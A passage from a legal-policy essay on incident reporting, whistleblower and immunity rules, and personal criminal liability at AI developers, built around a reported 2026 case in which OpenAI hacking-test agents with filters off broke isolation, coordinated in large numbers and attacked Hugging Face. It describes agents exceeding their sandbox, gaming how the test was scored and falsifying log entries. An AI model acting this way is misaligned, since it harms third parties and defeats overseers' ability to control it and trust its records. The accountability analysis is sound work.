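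They also object that a developer has to report an incident only if it decides that the incident shows increased risk, although officials need the report to make that judgement. Even when the duty applies, California requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description.

European law was only a slightly better fit. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so stolen data might not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. The Act also may not cover a model that the company never puts on the European market, such as the unreleased one that did most of the damage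 at Hugging Face.

California could soon fix some of this. The governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes a list of events that a developer must report even if no one is hurt, including a model getting around its controls or attacking a computer system on its own. A developer can observe these events, so it couldn't avoid reporting them by deciding that the risk was low. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't gain by not looking.

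### Protecting the person who speaks up

A company's duty to report depends on its staff telling managers what happened, or telling officials if the managers do nothing. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its response. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

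The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who stumbles on a problem may fall outside it. A report of a break-in at a small company's server may also go unprotected, because the break-in may not look like a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime or other breach of law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

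These laws stop an employer from punishing an engineer for reporting a problem, but a prosecutor could still charge her over her own mistake if she reported it. Whistleblower protection therefore works best for people who report someone else's misconduct, while the Danish law works best for people who report their own errors.

### Immunity, liability for hiding, or both

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer sets up a test environment badly and an agent briefly reaches the internet. If anyone punishes her for the error, she will lose $100,000 in pay and legal fees. Reporting it will cost her the equivalent of $5,000 in time and embarrassment, whatever the law is. If she keeps quiet, her average cost depends on the chance that someone finds out.

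| What the law does | She reports | She keeps quiet, with a 1 in 10 chance of discovery | She keeps quiet, with a 1 in 50 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes the error | $105,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Punishes the error and adds $400,000 for hiding it | $105,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Gives immunity for reporting, with nothing extra for hiding | $5,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Gives immunity for reporting and adds $400,000 for hiding | $5,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

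Reporting is her cheapest choice at both odds of discovery only when the law combines immunity with a penalty for hiding the problem. Without immunity, that penalty would have to exceed $950,000 at the higher odds and $5.15 million at the lower odds. The example ignores the many engineers who would report out of honesty. But Denmark chose this combination, and it is the best starting point for AI.

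In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give evidence that could convict her of a crime, so she could challenge a law that forced her to report her own offence. Giving her immunity from the use of her report would remove most of that objection. Companies don't have this right, so Congress could require reports from the developer without offering it immunity.

Immunity may make people less careful, because they can escape punishment by reporting a problem. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful anyway, since they are on the aircraft, but an AI engineer won't be in the hospital whose network her agent disrupts. The American limit of one forgiven violation in five years would help keep people careful, as would the Danish practice of retraining staff or moving them to other work.

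The company should get less protection than the engineer. An airline pays the FAA no civil penalty if it finds its own violation, discloses it promptly and fixes it. LawAI suggests weaker protection for Europe, where regulators would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. For a frontier developer, Arlen and Kraakman's reduced fine seems better than no fine. Victims should also keep their right to compensation.

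Immunity shouldn't cover executives' decisions that cause the problem, such as cutting the number of reviewers. Once an engineer's report reaches a manager, the manager knows about the danger and has a deadline for passing it on. A law could make it a crime for the manager to suppress the report after that. An engineer with immunity could then testify against the manager, much as an Uber lawyer with immunity did against Sullivan.

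Confidentiality will be harder to copy from aviation. One pilot is hard to identify among 10,000 reports a month, but an anonymous account of agents attacking a well-known company would quickly point to one of a handful of developers. The government could hide the engineer's name but rarely the company's. Krishnan reports that senators and Chris Painter of METR want more information about incidents made public, but Danish experience suggests that publicity could make staff willing to write less. A reasonable compromise would publish what happened and how the company fixed it, while keeping names and interview notes from the press and prosecutors. The reports would also be safer with a body that doesn't bring prosecutions. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a voluntary reporting system for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but a voluntary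 system would probably miss the incidents that companies most want to hide.

### How to find out

A rise in reports could mean more honesty or more incidents, so counting reports won't settle the question. Planted violations could test a developer's reporting as well as its monitoring. Outside evaluators would make a test agent escape its environment in ways a team should notice, then count how many cases the team reports within 72 hours.

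A developer could randomly assign its teams to four groups. One would receive a written promise that nobody will face discipline for a mistake they report promptly, another would receive a warning about penalties for hiding incidents, a third would receive both, and the fourth neither. Evaluators could then plant 100 incidents in each group, spread over enough teams that one careless team can't decide the result. If staff normally report half of the incidents, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 70 percent. It would test only the effect of company discipline, because a company can't promise immunity from prosecution. A state attorney general would have to make that promise to test the effect of prosecution.

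The content of the reports would also help show whether staff trust the system. Finland's transport regulator, Traficom, observes in *Reporting culture* that people using a new reporting system mostly describe other people's mistakes, and start to describe their own only when they trust it. If a developer's staff reported only faults in other companies' software, a rising number of reports would be little evidence of trust.

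Comparing states would tell researchers much less, since the same few developers work under the laws of all of them. It would be more useful to measure reporting within those companies before and after a law changes. California is about to rewrite its definition of a reportable incident, and before it does, researchers could plant test incidents to measure what share staff report under the current one.

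## Can blame be traced to a person inside an AI developer?

Even if every employee reported what she saw, prosecutors would still have to decide who was at fault. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of whether they could, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of it. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone over it.

### What people at OpenAI saw and decided

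OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. Staff switched off the filters that normally block such requests, because the filters would have made the models look less capable than they were. They relied instead on security monitoring and on isolation that should have kept the agents off the open internet.

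The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had several chances to notice the isolation failing.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training runs leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The report describes no decision |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
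| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker |
| July 7 | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 19–20 | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems, then signs of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and the last alert came six days after it ended. OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

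OpenAI then blocked the test and shut down the research model. Under its new rules, staff who receive a serious alert about a model's behaviour must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test could continue unless someone had a reason to stop it. OpenAI also promised to "clarify decision rights", meaning who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

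At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

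The terms agreed with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The outside evidence therefore covers the agents' actions, and almost everything known about what people did comes from OpenAI.

### Four posts and five rules

OpenAI named teams in its report but no individuals, and it didn't say who approved the restart on July 7. Suppose a different developer had the same record and divided the work as follows. The chief executive could stop any project. The head of safety ran incident response. The evaluation lead chose which safeguards to switch off and restarted the tests. The engineer on call in June advised that the test need not stop. The table analyzes these invented posts and makes no finding of guilt against anyone at OpenAI.

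| Rule (analysis, not findings of guilt) | Chief executive | Head of safety | Evaluation lead | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking law as it stands | Meant agents to enter someone else's computer, or knowingly helped | The same | The same; wanting them to attack practice targets isn't enough | The same |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably that he knowingly helped the company do without reasonable safeguards | The same, though her job makes knowledge easier to prove | Knowingly ran the agents, and was reckless in doing so | Probably that she knowingly helped |
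| Responsible-officer rule | Had the power to prevent the offence and didn't | Could order a stop, not just advise one | Had real power over the tests | Hard to reach, because she only gave advice |
| Reasonable-steps duty | Didn't make sure that somebody had the job and the power to stop tests | Didn't set up a working way to pass on alerts | Only if the company had named her as a senior manager | Not covered |
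| Failure-to-prevent offence | No personal liability | No personal liability | No personal liability | No personal liability |

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the legal question is more complicated when an agent breaks in than when a person does. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that running a very capable model with its safeguards off, in a system with some link to the outside, could count as reckless.

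Their theory has a gap because the part of the hacking law they rely on covers reckless damage only if prosecutors prove that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. The lawyers cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988 and did more damage than he expected. But Morris wrote it to enter other people's computers, whereas the evaluation lead wanted her agents to attack practice targets.

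A June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. It may make a prosecution more likely, but it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would remove much of this difficulty. Prosecutors would have to show that a developer had reason to know its agents could hack, and a developer running a hacking test obviously has such reason. The main question at trial would then be whether the safeguards were reasonable. The evaluation lead would probably be the person most exposed, since she knowingly ran the agents. Murphy said the bill would threaten the heads of AI companies, but it would be easier to use against someone two or three levels below them.

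Under a responsible-officer rule, by contrast, prosecutors could convict the chief executive without proving that he had heard of the test, but only if Congress had first made the company's conduct an offence. The facts resemble those in *Park*, in which a warning about one warehouse came before the violation at another. Here, the first warning was the agents' takeover of an internal service on July 5, and the attack on Hugging Face came after the restart.

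Under a reasonable-steps duty, the head of safety would have to explain why managers in July did not know about a message board that staff had noticed by June. OpenAI reported that its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response. That could be a good defence to a charge that requires knowledge, but it is a poor answer to a regulator asking whether anyone had arranged for leaders to be told. The penalty for breaching the duty would probably be a fine or a ban.

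A failure-to-prevent offence would put only the company on trial, with the four employees as witnesses. The company could show that it took the compromised service offline the day it found the problem and fixed the parts it understood. Prosecutors would answer that it restarted the tests two days later without understanding how the agents were cooperating. They could also quote OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company would reply that it built that monitoring with hindsight.

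So far the authorities have mostly pursued the company. California sued two OpenAI entities on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, and left room to add up to 100 unnamed defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state seeks a court order, repayment of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The court order probably matters more than the penalties, which would total $200,000 per defendant if a court counted 80 violations.

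The journalist Karl Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley opened a Senate inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless". Hawley was speaking as a politician, and no court has ruled on whether anyone was legally reckless.

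### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the result, and whether pressure or ignorance excuses her, though ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have known. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that may punish someone who had little control. He also rejected blaming everyone, because that treats a person who objected like the person who overruled her.

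Thompson's questions may not identify anyone who is clearly to blame in the Hugging Face case. The attack came from tests that OpenAI restarted in July, after it had taken the compromised service offline. So although the June advice looks like the obvious mistake, stopping the June test might have changed nothing unless it had led someone to investigate the messages. The restart contributed more directly, but whoever approved it may not have known about the messages. The people who did know may not have realised that anyone was about to approve a restart, so all of them could have acted reasonably on what they knew.

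A simple calculation shows why it is hard to blame one person. Suppose four employees check a dangerous test, and each spots the danger half the time when careful and never when careless. If all four are careful, the danger gets past them about 6 percent of the time. If one is careless, that rises to about 12 percent, so she can truthfully say that her lapse made little difference. If all four are careless, the danger always gets through, but each can say that she expected the others to be careful, in which case her lapse would have added only about 6 percentage points to the risk. A court that judged them one at a time might acquit all four.

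Companies can reduce this problem by giving one person the authority and information to make the decision. OpenAI came close to admitting that its decision rights were unclear when it promised to clarify them. If they were, prosecutors would have trouble convicting anyone except the people who should have made them clear.

### Who gets the blame

When many people contribute to a failure, blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person with limited control over a complicated automated system can likewise absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the technology and the company that built it.

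In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers from two to one and had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. It wasn't unfair to hold her responsible for her inattention, but nobody was prosecuted for the decision to use one safety driver when the car needed two.

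Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot, was the only individual to stand criminal trial over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the FAA about the plane's flight software, while the managers who had extended the software's power never stood trial. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The on-call engineer is the most likely scapegoat at an AI developer. Her June advice is a clear, dated human decision, which a jury can understand more easily than a year of choices about staffing and deadlines. Safety staff are also exposed, because their job is to write down dangers. If a head of safety sends five memos about weak monitoring, the memos prove that she knew about it, while a chief executive who never read them can claim that he didn't. Any offence that depends on knowledge therefore puts people who look for problems at greater risk than people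 who avoid hearing about them.

Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting personal liability to people who had the power to stop the test, and by letting anyone who was overruled use a written objection as a defence. The defence shouldn't cover a manager who could have stopped the test herself but only wrote memos. If a company gave its head of safety that power on paper, a court should check whether she could have used it without losing her job.

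### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Under most of the rules in the table, a defendant will say that nobody could have predicted what the agents did. OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the models were unusually persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. The agents also used previously unknown software flaws. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows that even one of the outside investigators, who studies how models misbehave, was surprised.

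That argument is serious, but it proves less than it seems to, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm and rarely require her to have foreseen exactly how it happened. The question is whether a careful evaluation lead would have seen a real risk that agents told to hack, with their safeguards off, would hack something they shouldn't, even if she could not have predicted a message board or the choice of Hugging Face as a target.

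The number of agents matters too, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to break out, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one would try. A developer can't dismiss behaviour as rare when it runs enough agents to make it likely. Only one agent had to succeed once it could share what it had learned with the others.

California's lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state points to signs that OpenAI missed or ignored, and to nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI's technical report helps the state's case because it describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a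 high score, as a long-standing problem that OpenAI has studied for years.

An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but if every lab has identified the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Whether they could have foreseen it depends on when they identified it, and Anthropic found its own intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

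Dates could also weaken the state's figure of 80 incidents. Only incidents that staff knew about before July 7 can show what the evaluation lead should have expected when she restarted the tests, so the state's argument is much weaker if 10 of the 80 qualify than if 60 do. The incidents also vary in seriousness, and OpenAI counted them itself.

A company's years of general warnings that AI could become dangerous are not an admission that one of its test environments is leaking. The July 5 discovery is far stronger evidence, because it showed that agents in this test had taken control of a system they weren't supposed to. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that a careful person would have waited longer before restarting. To prove recklessness, she would also need evidence that someone realised the repairs might not be enough, such as a message from an engineer asking for another week. OpenAI's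 report describes no such message.

Later defendants will find it harder to claim that they did not foresee the harm. Any evaluation lead who has read OpenAI's report knows that agents can cooperate, break out of a test and attack a third party. If she runs a similar test without checking for these things, prosecutors can prove that she knew of the risk by showing that she had read the report. This is the best reason to expect personal liability to become more practical as incidents accumulate.

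It also puts companies that publish warnings at a disadvantage, because they supply evidence against their own staff. A law could reduce this disadvantage by treating a published incident report as notice to every frontier developer. A competitor that kept quiet about its own incidents would then have no advantage in court from not having written the report.

### When agents write the code

The role-by-role analysis assumes that a person made each decision, but this is becoming less true. Anthropic said in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks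 that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These are the companies' own figures, and they don't settle who is responsible for the work. The share of merged code that models wrote doesn't measure how carefully people read it. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of research, and people still supervised the work it counted as led by Claude. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

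Even so, engineers are moving from writing changes to approving them. Suppose an agent writes a network setting that accidentally connects a test to the internet, and an engineer approves it along with 59 other changes that day. Even if she did nothing else for eight hours, she had only eight minutes for each. A prosecutor could call her careless, but she would be another moral crumple zone, because somebody else decided that one person should check 60 changes.

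If a second agent checks the setting and no person reads it, nobody has made the mistake in a sense that criminal law recognises. The only human decision left is the one to let agents change test environments without human review, so the right person to question is whoever made it, whether the evaluation lead or the chief executive. TSB's chief information officer was held responsible for relying on a supplier's unchecked assurance, and an executive who relies on an agent's unchecked assurance could be held responsible in the same way.

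Greater use of agents would therefore move responsibility to more senior people in the company, if somebody recorded who had delegated what. Without that record, responsibility could disappear.

### Records that would name someone

A few documents would have answered most of the questions that OpenAI's report leaves open. One is an approval for each dangerous test, naming the person who agreed to switch off safeguards and listing the protections they were relying on. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record this before they start, along with their assessment of the risk, as a defence to a charge of recklessness. If the assessment turned out to be dishonest, prosecutors could use the same record to identify who approved the test.

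Another record is a log of alerts showing who received each one, what they concluded and whom they told. At OpenAI, such a log would show how far news of the message board got. Each decision to restart a test or release a model also needs a record that names the approver and lists unresolved warnings and any staff objections. The fourth record names whoever allowed agents to do a piece of work without review.

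The agents' own logs are harder to rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, though the falsifications they noticed were small tests. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, using OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and they called these agents often unreliable. A defence lawyer would raise both the falsified entries and the reliance on AI analysis. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, told senators that developers should have to preserve their agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call. Developers would also need to store it where the agents can't alter it.

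Investigators may not be able to get the records that companies already have. OpenAI brought in outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help its lawyers. American courts often protect material prepared for a lawsuit from disclosure, although they have ordered companies to hand over some security reports. The law should therefore require companies to keep basic records of each decision when they make it, before any lawyer is involved.

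The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries into which safeguards were active and which training caused the misbehaviour. Such voluntary inquiries would help developers prevent another incident, but they aren't designed to establish which manager approved what. Neither California nor New York requires developers to name the person who approved a test or a release.

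An auditor could easily check whether a developer's decisions can be traced to individuals. She would pick 20 past decisions at random, such as restarts, releases and dismissed alerts, and ask the company to show within two days who made each one and what that person had read. If the company could do this for only 12 of them, a prosecutor might never find anyone to charge for the other eight.

How much personal liability depends on records of internal decisions varies with the rule. Prosecutors could use a responsible-officer rule against a chief executive with little more than an organisation chart as evidence, because they mainly have to prove that he had the power to stop the test. The rule is therefore practical without any process law, but it would punish a chief executive who had built good controls almost as readily as one who hadn't. To reach anyone below him, or to distinguish recklessness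 from bad luck, prosecutors need to know who decided what and what they knew at the time. At present, each company decides whether to record this.
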